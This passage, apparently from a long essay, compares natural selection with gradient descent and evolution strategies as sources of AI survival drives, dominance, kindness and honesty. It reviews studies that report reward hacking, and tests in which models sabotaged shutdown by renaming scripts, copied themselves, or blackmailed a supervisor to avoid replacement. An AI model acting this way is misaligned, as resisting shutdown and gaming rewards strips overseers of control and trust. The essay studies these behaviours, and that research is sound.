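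A replication on two small models found the opposite ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO, which came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. The two studies overlap on Countdown:

| Model and method | Accuracy in Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy in Abdi and colleagues |
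|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO (best result) | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO (best result) | 14.5% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy on the same model and task differs almost fourfold between the studies. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, training settings or evaluation method may explain the discrepancy. The two GRPO results differ by more than most of the gaps between GRPO and the evolution strategy, so neither study establishes which method is better in general.

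### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. With no penalty or a weak one, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy never produced such a model in four runs at each setting, although it used no penalty and reached similar rewards.

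Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is the averaging effect that Lehman and colleagues described. A trick that works only at a precise setting of the weights will fail in most perturbed copies, so the evolution strategy does not select it. The second is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO picks each token partly by chance, so it can produce a nonsense symbol and then reinforce it. The evolution strategy randomizes only the weights, and each copy then writes its most probable tokens. If the second explanation is right, a gradient method that explored differently might avoid the problem too.

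The result is encouraging but narrow, since it concerns one model and one crude trick. The averaging explanation also offers no protection against a trick that works over a wide range of weights. The earlier model of a system that endorses statements illustrates this. Its output was a · T + b · E, where T is whether a statement is true and E is whether the evaluator believes it, and in training the two always agreed. For true statements, the error depends on how far a + b is from 1. If each weight receives random noise with variance σ², the average squared gap is

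(a + b − 1)² + 2σ²

The honest system (a = 1, b = 0) and one that only echoes the evaluator (a = 0, b = 1) get the same average, 2σ², so an evolution strategy does not favor the honest one. Deception that depends on a general skill, such as predicting what an evaluator wants, may be robust in this way.

### Drift and forgetting

The most closely controlled comparison is by Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained the same 4-billion-weight model with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, a gradient-based method, using the same 200 training questions for each of four tasks (Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension). They switched off GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. After 300 training steps on a single task, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

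The researchers then trained networks on the tasks one after another, limiting the evolution strategy to 100 steps per task because longer training made its networks lose earlier skills.

| | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in weight space after one task | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Distance moved after four tasks | 173.0 | 1.8 |
| Change on a test of general knowledge | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
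| Change on a test of following instructions | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

Random drift accounts for almost all the distance that the evolution strategy covered. Most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward, so the scores carry no information about them and the average of 30 random perturbations is simply another random step. For d weights, T steps and N copies, pure drift would cover a distance of

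α · √(Td/N)

With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, this comes to 86.6, very close to the measured 87.3. For 400 steps it gives 173.2. Each weight moved by only about 0.0014 in the first task, but the total drift is large because there are 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 copies would cut the drift to a tenth but take a hundred times as much computation per step.

Under evolutionary search, the large model kept drifting where gradient descent stops, as the earlier toy network with two weights suggested it would. The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of weights in various proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as either set alone. The two solutions are far apart but lie on a broad plateau around the model both started from.

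Most of this drift didn't affect the trained task, but some of it affected other behaviour. In the median of three runs, training on mathematics changed the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions by 0.31 on a standard measure with the evolution strategy, and by 0.01 with GRPO. The results varied a lot between runs. In a single run on a different model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% while the evolution strategy trained the model on the three later tasks, but rose from 38% to 40% with GRPO.

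Abdi and colleagues found a similar loss. When they trained a model with an evolution strategy, it had almost finished learning Countdown after 200 steps. But as training continued, its score on a test of common sense, a skill it already had, kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, that score stayed stable. They measured only one older skill, in one model.

These results matter for traits that a later reward does not measure. Suppose a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests and a developer then trains it on chemistry problems. GRPO would probably leave most of the weights behind the refusals unchanged, while an evolution strategy would change them at random. Mutations can similarly degrade a trait once nothing selects for it, as has happened to the eyes of some cave fish. Drift would erode unwanted habits as readily as useful ones. Neither study tested refusals, honesty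 or any other social behaviour.

### Goals, genomes and rivals

The language-model studies come closest to isolating the effect of the update rule, because both methods start from the same weights and optimize the same reward. But the methods still differ in where they add randomness and how many steps they take. More importantly, gradient descent produced the starting model. If that model picked up a fear of death or a habit of kindness from human text, both methods start with that trait, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning cannot show whether evolution would have created it.

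None of these searches uses anything like a real genome, which has to build a brain through development. The evolution strategies change billions of weights directly, and a Picbreeder network's genome lists every unit and connection. The genomic bottleneck experiments imitate development but mostly rely on gradient descent.

The searches also lack the kind of rivalry that could favor dominance. A perturbed copy's influence on the update depends on how the other 29 score, but it cannot take their resources, threaten them or help them, and the update combines all 30 into one model. Picbreeder's networks competed for people's attention but never interacted. In every comparison, both the evolved and the gradient-trained networks lacked the conditions that favor animals that fight over resources or help their relatives.

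Finally, the researchers measured accuracy, length of answers, walking and drawing. They did not test a capable agent in a situation where two possible motives would lead it to act differently. A simple first test could build on the simulated mouse that learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers could train many mice with each method, move the cheese, and count how many from each group still go to the corner. For language models, they could reward answers that are both true and welcome to the evaluator, then check which models stay truthful when the truth is unwelcome.

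## Self-preservation, dominance, kindness and honesty as test cases

People worry that AI systems will resist being switched off and seek control, and hope that they will be kind and honest. Humans have all four tendencies to some degree, partly because of natural selection. The differences between natural selection and gradient descent matter more for some of these traits than for others, and an AI is also more likely to acquire some of them in another way.

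### Zador and LeCun on survival and dominance

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the best-known case against a survival drive in AI in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals the goal of survival. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was also key to social dominance and so helped individuals reproduce, which is why people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

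Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the males sometimes fight over mates. They conclude that dominance-seeking correlates with testosterone more than with intelligence.

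Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so comparing them suggests that the drive for dominance depends on competition for mates. Pretraining involves no mates or rivals, so animal dominance is a poor guide to what it produces. The comparison doesn't help explain self-preservation, because both sexes avoid death. On self-preservation, Zador and LeCun rely only on AI's different origin, which doesn't rule out other causes. An elephant may also push another away from a waterhole only because it is thirsty, and an AI with no desire for rank might similarly seek control of something it needs.

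### Staying on to finish a task

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton argues from instrumental convergence that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will make survival one of them. He does not mention evolution in this argument.

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Suppose an agent values the outcome at U if it stays on and at P if someone shuts it down, and the chance of shutdown is p. It expects

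(1 − p)U + pP = U − p(U − P)

The agent does better by making shutdown less likely if U is greater than P, and by pressing the button itself if P is greater. If its work is finished and it has no other goals, U and P are equal and it has no reason to do either. An animal that fears death, by contrast, keeps avoiding death even when it has nothing left to do.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result in 2024. His proof assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards, so it doesn't apply to an agent that objects to tampering. Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about the informal argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one goal while harming another. If finishing seven more problems is worth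 7 to an agent and obeying its user is worth 10, it will let the user switch it off.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, doubts that intelligent agents reason as Hinton describes. She points out that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them. But people who fetch coffee have many other goals, and more resources would hardly help them get it. Her example doesn't show what an agent would do if it had a long, difficult task that it valued far above everything else.

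The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raises a deeper objection, that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and would fall apart without constant upkeep. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. A robot that overheated when it worked and lost its skills when it rested would have something at stake, and might ask to postpone a task. On this view, survival has to be a system's most basic concern and cannot be a subgoal.

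Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, and his argument counts against an animal-like survival drive in current AI. It doesn't settle whether AI will behave as if it had one, because a system can disable its off switch without caring about itself, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without feeling the cold.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine contrasts this with transcripts of the test, which was run by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a reason to survive by showing it a company email that said its replacement would not share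 this goal, and they spelled out how it could copy itself.

A larger study used less dramatic instructions. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models mathematics problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

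When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when they told it that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that this is one study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. All three models date from 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

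Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in a similar set-up. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) applies a stricter test, under which a model complies only if it runs the command immediately after the warning. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
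| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The low figure in the first row includes a lot of fairly innocent behaviour, such as saving results or submitting answers early. In the second version, though, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. When given clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their trials each.

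The last two rows are the most informative, because a survival drive should have made the model resist more when replacement was permanent and keep resisting after the task was over. Resistance appeared only when shutdown interfered with the task, as the algebra predicts for an agent that stays on as a means to an end. However, the models may not have treated the threat as real. Among the trials where Gemini failed to comply, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of cases in the first version and 89% in the second.

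*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) claims the first evidence of genuine survival instincts in language models, because some agents in a simulated world put their own existence ahead of cooperation when they were under threat. In another test in the same study, agents were told to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal poison zone, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Behavior that such an order always overrides is hard to call a survival instinct, although a model may not treat death in a simulation as its own.

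A commenter on the DeepMind study thinks it misses the real concern, which is that instructions may override a model's reasons for staying on without removing them. The commenter argues that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task, and expects these reasons to grow stronger as models train on longer tasks. One of the researchers replies that the results can be explained by narrow reasoning, in which a model sees that shutdown would keep it from finishing its current task, so they are not evidence that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answers that instrumental convergence only ever meant this narrow reasoning repeated across many tasks.

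The tests provide almost no evidence that models fear death as evolved animals do, so they don't contradict Zador and LeCun's conclusion about instincts. But they show that some models will sabotage a shutdown to finish simple math problems, which undermines the essay's reassurance that machines will remain under our command.

### Blackmail and stories about AI

A language model might also resist shutdown because characters in its training text do. In an experiment by Anthropic, a Claude 4 model learned from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

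Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behavior mainly to pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, so it didn't cover a model acting alone with access to tools. They think the model read the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic blaming internet text that presents AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

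To reduce blackmail, the researchers trained models on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused the blackmail in the first place. In the example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model reasons that shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal. This is Hinton's argument, and the model could have worked it out, copied it from fiction, or both.

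Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of text more directly by pretraining four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, and the models differed only in what they read about AI. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents matched scenarios in the first set of questions but not the second:

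| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the small rise from 45% to 51% may reflect answers that depended less on the question rather than a stronger tendency towards self-preservation. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, especially as a similar fall occurred on questions that the added documents did not cover. The improvement also lasted: after identical further training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harmful effect of the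 stories about bad AI did not last, since the model trained on them ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text.

With most discussion of AI removed from its training data, the model still made bad choices 31% of the time. These could come from guessing, from human characters in the remaining text who cling to life or power, or from the usefulness of the bad option. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that a language model's apparent attitude to survival can depend heavily on its training text, a dependence with no parallel in an animal's fear of death.

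### Soares on niceness

The case against inheriting kindness resembles Zador and LeCun's case against inheriting dominance. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares gives four reasons why he thinks a hopeful view of kindness is a poor guide to AI. On that view, any young mind that grows up among others may tend to become kind, because caring about people in a way they can verify is useful. The supporting evidence is that humans are good at detecting cheats and that sociopaths have not taken over the population.

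The first is that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but there are other ways to form alliances. An agent could instead build a reputation for keeping its word. An AI might also be able to make its reasoning easy for others to inspect, which humans can't do.

Soares's second reason is that human kindness depends on many details, such as how far someone adopts another person's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke them. An AI could adopt some concern for its partners but differ so much in these details that people would not recognise the result as kindness. Power corrupts people, for example, and a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had learned to guard against.

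Soares also suspects that empathy depends on how the human brain works. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain can cause pain. An AI might model people in a completely different format from the one it uses to represent itself, and have nothing that corresponds to pain. Such a difference in format seems less certain for language models than it did for AI in general, because a language model uses the same weights to predict what people write and to write its own replies. Its models of people and of itself may therefore overlap considerably, though that overlap would not by itself make another person's suffering matter to it.

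Finally, Soares expects that a capable AI would notice conflicts among its own values and resolve them. It might be kind to a person in front of its camera and indifferent to people it can't see. It could then extend its kindness to them or discard kindness as a mistake. In his human example, someone who enjoys being snide about rival groups has a small doubt about it and, on reflection, gives it up. Reflection can therefore remove cruelty as well as kindness, so the argument supports uncertainty about the result more than it supports a bad result.

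The first three reasons apply equally to dominance for its own sake. Triumph, envy and the wish for revenge involve as much human detail as kindness does, and there are other ways to obtain resources. Soares's reasons don't apply to control as a means to some other goal, because that requires no particular human emotion.

### Looking friendly and being friendly

*Niceness is unnatural* mentions the genome only in passing. Yudkowsky and Soares give it a larger role in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, because they think general dispositions take fewer genes than detailed rules. They argue that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and that making them real friends was simpler than encoding a complete guide to faking and lying. A model trained by gradient descent has enough room to store such a guide.

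Limited storage alone can't explain why humans ended up with something simpler. A guide that marked 1,000 kinds of situation as safe or unsafe for lying would take only 1,000 bits, a trivial amount for a genome or a language model. Recognising the situations would be harder. If Turner is right, genes can't locate a learned concept such as a gullible listener, whereas later training can act on it once a model has learned it from text.

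The argument's own example of lions shows that the bottleneck of a small genome isn't enough to produce kindness. Lion brains also develop from one, yet males often kill each other's cubs. Something about early human life must also have favoured genuine friends, perhaps the ability of other humans to see through false ones. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the genome as only one contributing factor. But if the ability to detect false friends was the main reason kindness evolved, developers who became good at detecting false friendliness in AI might recreate some of the pressure without a bottleneck.

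Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" about the language models of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four successive operations each, so it performs at most about 500 steps in a row before producing a token. They picture such a model as a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns, including patterns of conduct as well as facts, with some deeper structures. Such a model might be honest in many separate situations without any general concern for honesty. They concede that the models of 2025 were harder to call shallow, and models that reason at length before they answer can take many more steps.

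### Whether people learn to be kind

Defenders of kindness have replied that genes don't make people kind directly. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* starts by observing that people often help others at a cost to their own reproduction, for example by adopting children, giving money to strangers and protecting tigers. In the discussion that follows, a commenter argues that evolution shaped how people learn rather than their values. The commenter concludes that researchers could study how people learn to be kind without recreating the conditions in which kindness evolved, just as the Wright brothers studied birds without breeding them.

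Other commenters doubt that kin selection or repeated dealings would make a very powerful AI nice, since it would share no genes with us and would gain little from our cooperation. One adds that people treat one another well but treat weaker animals badly, and that AI might come to see humans as people see ants.

The defender replies that the human learning process would need little extra selection to produce the kindness we would want in an AI. If one person in n is that kind, the extra selection is log₂(n) bits, the amount needed to pick the kindest of n people. That is about 10 bits for one in a thousand and about 30 for one in a billion, while one token of pretraining text can supply up to 17 bits.

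The calculation starts from the wrong place. It measures the distance between an ordinary person and an unusually kind one, when both already have a human brain and a human childhood. If Byrnes is right that human values rest on innate social drives, a developer would first have to supply a substitute for those drives, and nobody knows how many bits that would take. The reply is still useful because it directs attention to how children learn kindness. People can study that now, while they mostly can't study how kindness evolved.

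### Learning kindness from text and training

Language models may not need those drives, because they can learn from people who have them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that learning to predict people doesn't necessarily give a model their character. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who could become very good at predicting conversations between aliens without becoming like the aliens.

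The experiments on text about AI weaken this objection. Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI changed what a model chose when it was the AI in question. If the model kept its knowledge of characters apart from its own conduct, the stories should only have made it better at describing such AIs. The choices were answers to multiple-choice questions, which are arguably still predictions about what an assistant would do, but Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in tests where models could take actions. These results don't show that a model cares about anyone, but they do show that predicting a character and acting like one are less separate than the alien comparison suggests.

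Developers can also train good conduct directly, which is a further reply to Soares. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, using tests that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training first on about 10,000 examples of a model declining very similar temptations reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

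The researchers then trained models on examples in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These examples looked much less like the tests, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like temptations. Models trained on the advice also did better on a broader check of their conduct, whereas training on the temptations tended to fix behaviour only in similar situations.

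These results partly support both sides. A model that learns to decline one kind of temptation but still misbehaves elsewhere roughly fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of many separate patterns. But the effects of training on advice carried over to situations the training had never covered, so gradient descent can produce fairly general dispositions when the examples include reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested, or assume that the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

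Good character may also bring unwelcome traits with it. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of written principles. One set described an agent that is virtuous in Aristotle's sense, meaning that it is honest, just and temperate but also has self-worth and independent projects. Another described an agent that accepts human authority and the role people give it. With more training, the virtuous models became more inclined to resist monitoring, stand their ground and seek power. They were also especially good at refusing ordinary harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons. The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power but the easiest to talk into causing harm.

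Part of this follows from the design, because the virtuous principles explicitly valued autonomy. A developer could write principles that praised kindness and left autonomy out. But human writing seldom portrays a good person as willing to accept death without asking for a reason, so a model that learns goodness from that writing may also learn to expect a reason.

### Whether each side applies the differences evenly

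Zador and LeCun are fairly consistent. They reject the inference that AI will seek dominance because evolved animals do, and they don't claim that AI will be kind because humans are. They expect AI to have whatever goals people give it. A reader who accepted both their essay and the argument that human niceness is a good sign for AI would be treating evolution as a guide only when it predicts something pleasant.

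Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, comes closer to that, since he rejects wild animals as a model for AI but accepts domesticated ones. The distinction is principled, because people do the selecting in domestication. But dogs descend from wolves, which already lived in cooperative groups, so natural selection supplied much of what breeders used to make dogs friendly. AI developers start instead with whatever a model has absorbed from human text, including fear of death and love of power. Breeding shows that people can strengthen a trait they want, but it is weaker evidence about whether unwanted traits will go away.

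Soares, one of the pessimists, can answer a similar charge of inconsistency. He dismisses human kindness as an accident of our history, yet he expects AI to resist shutdown and seek power. He bases that expectation on instrumental convergence, which would apply to a mind with any history, and not on animal behaviour, which would make his views inconsistent. He also treats human evolution as a warning that goals drift from what a process selected for. This fits his view of kindness, because the more a trait depends on accidental details, the less likely a developer is to get exactly the trait they wanted.

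Both sides are most likely to apply a double standard when they argue about imitation. A pessimist who thinks that predicting kind people doesn't make a model kind should also accept that predicting ruthless computers doesn't make it ruthless, and so can't treat blackmail in a fictional company as proof that the model wants to survive. An optimist who dismisses the blackmail as role-play can't take a chatbot's warmth as proof that it cares. Mitchell avoids this double standard. She doubts that current models want anything, but warns that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

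For survival and dominance, it often matters little whether a system has the motive or only the behaviour, because a system that sabotages its off switch is dangerous either way. The motive matters more for kindness and honesty, which are harder to replace with an imitation. The table shows how much each difference weakens the inference from evolved organisms to AI, and lists what else could produce each trait or something like it.

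| Difference in AI training | Survival drive | Dominance | Kindness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offspring, rivals or relatives in pretraining | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| No genes to build innate drives | Weakened | Weakened if the trait is innate | Weakened if the trait is innate | Weakened if the trait is innate |
| No genomic bottleneck | Little affected | Perhaps weakened | Perhaps weakened | Perhaps weakened |
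| A gradient for every weight | Little affected | Weakened where fighting lowers the score | Weakened where generosity lowers the score | Weakened where truth lowers the score |
| A signal that developers choose | Weakened unless staying on earns reward | Weakened unless beating rivals earns reward | Weakened unless kind conduct earns reward | Weakened unless truthfulness earns reward |
| **Other routes that remain** | Staying on to finish a task; copying stories about AI | Control as a means to a goal; copying human rivalry; training against rivals | Copying human kindness; direct training | Copying honest people; direct training on claims that people can check |

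## Whether known differences defeat the analogy

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a known difference can defeat the comparison with evolution, not just weaken it. If we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden leap in ability, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then he thinks we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He applies the same reasoning to goals and concludes that the gap between human values and genetic fitness gives no reason to expect unintended goals in AI.

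### Landmines as hubcaps

Pope imagines engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes has exploded, but someone warns that more powerful ones might, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

Pope thinks other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. They may still have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records would mislead them. They might add armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, which would not prevent fuel tank fires. So the example allows that AI could be dangerous for reasons specific to AI.

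The landmines stand for the fact that brains learned a vast amount and lost nearly all of it at death. However, nobody doubts that a landmine explains an explosion, while people still dispute what caused the human leap.

### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, calls the rule "quite a leap". He argues that applying it elsewhere would mean discarding most reasoning from past cases, because it excludes any case whose mechanism we understand and don't find in the present one. He also draws a different lesson from the cars. If major companies used landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market, that would be useful evidence about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

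His main argument starts from a hypothetical history in which civilisation developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and most people consciously tried to spread their genes. In that case we would surely worry less about AI than we do now, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more.

Pope replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If search processes in general tend to produce sudden leaps, the human leap was almost certain. But Pope thinks it was almost certain even if they don't, because culture suddenly let people keep what earlier generations had learned. On his view, the human leap is therefore little evidence of a general tendency.

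Both writers can be partly right. Suppose the leap was certain if the general tendency exists, and 95% likely if it doesn't. Observing the leap then multiplies the odds that the tendency exists by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which barely changes them. Observing no leap would have ruled the tendency out. Mowshowitz's imagined history would therefore have been strong evidence, but that doesn't mean the real history is. He later agreed that we learn little from an outcome that was bound to happen, but added that people discuss evolution because its mechanisms weren't obvious to most of them until they saw the results.

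In reply to the charge that his rule discards too much, Pope accepts that evolution and AI development share causes, but says these can play different roles. For example, a more powerful search that runs for longer makes more progress. From this we would expect the present trend in AI to continue, but we would expect a leap in human history, because culture made roughly a billion times more learning usable within a short period. Confirming that the cause operated in human history therefore changes the forecast for AI very little.

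A reader defends Pope with a comparison to voting. Natural selection usually favours individuals over groups, for reasons biologists understand, but that doesn't imply that elections can't favour political parties, because the voting rules have groups built into them. This seems right, and it shows that Pope's rule need not discard every past case. The rule applies only where someone can identify the mechanism behind a past case and show that the new case lacks it.

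### How well people understand the mechanism

The 95% in the example represents confidence that culture alone would have caused the leap. Jan Kulveit's objections, such as the many ways animals already passed on what they learned, are reasons to lower that figure. At 50%, observing the leap doubles the odds of a general tendency. This is modest evidence, so doubts about the mechanism restore some support for the evolutionary argument but do not make it strong.

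The second condition is also open to dispute. Pope thinks AI development already keeps what it learns. Another reader of Mowshowitz's essay, writing in 2023, points out that a mathematician can read a colleague's proof of a theorem and use the theorem at once in other proofs. A language model trained on the same proof gets better at reproducing it, but needs many more examples before it can use the theorem freely. The reader also cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. If he is right, AI still lacks part of what culture gave people, and could improve suddenly when it acquires that part. The gap is probably smaller now, because agents that keep notes can reuse some of what they learn.

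Some traits meet Pope's conditions more easily than others. Fighting among male elephant seals meets both when the forecast is about pretraining, so under the rule we should ignore it. Human kindness fails the first condition because nobody is sure how it evolved, so it remains weak evidence.

### How abstractly to describe the two processes

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, describe natural selection and gradient descent as "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". The two processes match at that level of detail, but not if the description also mentions genomes, rivals or a gradient for every weight. Someone can therefore make the analogy succeed or fail by choosing how much detail to include.

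Pope and Mowshowitz disagree partly about this choice. Pope's conditions for repeating the human leap require developers to build an inner learner deliberately and give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process. Mowshowitz asks why it must be deliberate, and why the inner learner would need more than just enough optimisation to outrun the outer process. Pope answers that his list describes what would repeat the human leap for the same reasons, and was not meant to cover every way an AI's goals could go wrong. On that reading, the list leaves open whether a looser match to the human case would be enough for an AI's goals to go wrong.

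One way to choose a level of description is to ask whether any process that fits the description would produce the trait. A network that sorts photographs also comes from a search that rewards behaviour, but it shows no sign of wanting to survive. An explanation of survival drives therefore needs something more specific, such as a link between staying intact and being rewarded. An explanation of unintended habits needs much less detail, since the same kind of search, with no genome and no rivals, produced the simulated mouse that headed for the corner instead of the cheese.

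Some lessons from animal breeding apply to AI training more widely than others. *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. In another case, selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Both cases show that selection can produce the intended result in a way the breeder didn't want, and this is also true of training. But a hen can gain from bullying only if she has neighbours, so the more specific lesson, that selecting for output produces bullies, applies to AI agents that compete with each other and not to a model that trains alone.

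### Whether the differences affect the lesson

In Davis's dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says the differences aren't "relevant to the morals I draw". Evolution is the only known case in which an outer search produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence did not end up wanting what the search had selected for.

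The optimist replies that training often does produce what developers train for. For example, researchers who examined a network trained on a type of arithmetic problem found that it had learned a genuine method for solving such problems. The pessimist accepts this, and would even expect the shortest program that gives correct answers for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ to work for larger numbers too. But he thinks this is a fact about arithmetic and short programs, and that it doesn't show an AI will share its developers' aims.

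The optimist then says that one difference does matter. Selection depended only on which genes spread, so many different sets of desires could succeed. Developers can specify the right outputs for billions of inputs, which leaves far fewer possibilities. The pessimist answers that a good future might require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals exactly right, which a random guess would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and that current methods might supply only a few of those bits. The optimist doubts that the target is so small.

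By then their disagreement has little to do with evolution. We can't learn from human history how many bits a good future requires, or how many a given training method supplies. The pessimist's lesson holds despite the differences if it is only that good results don't guarantee the intended motive. But if he means that the motive will be nothing like the intended one, dense supervision is directly relevant and he needs a separate reply to it.

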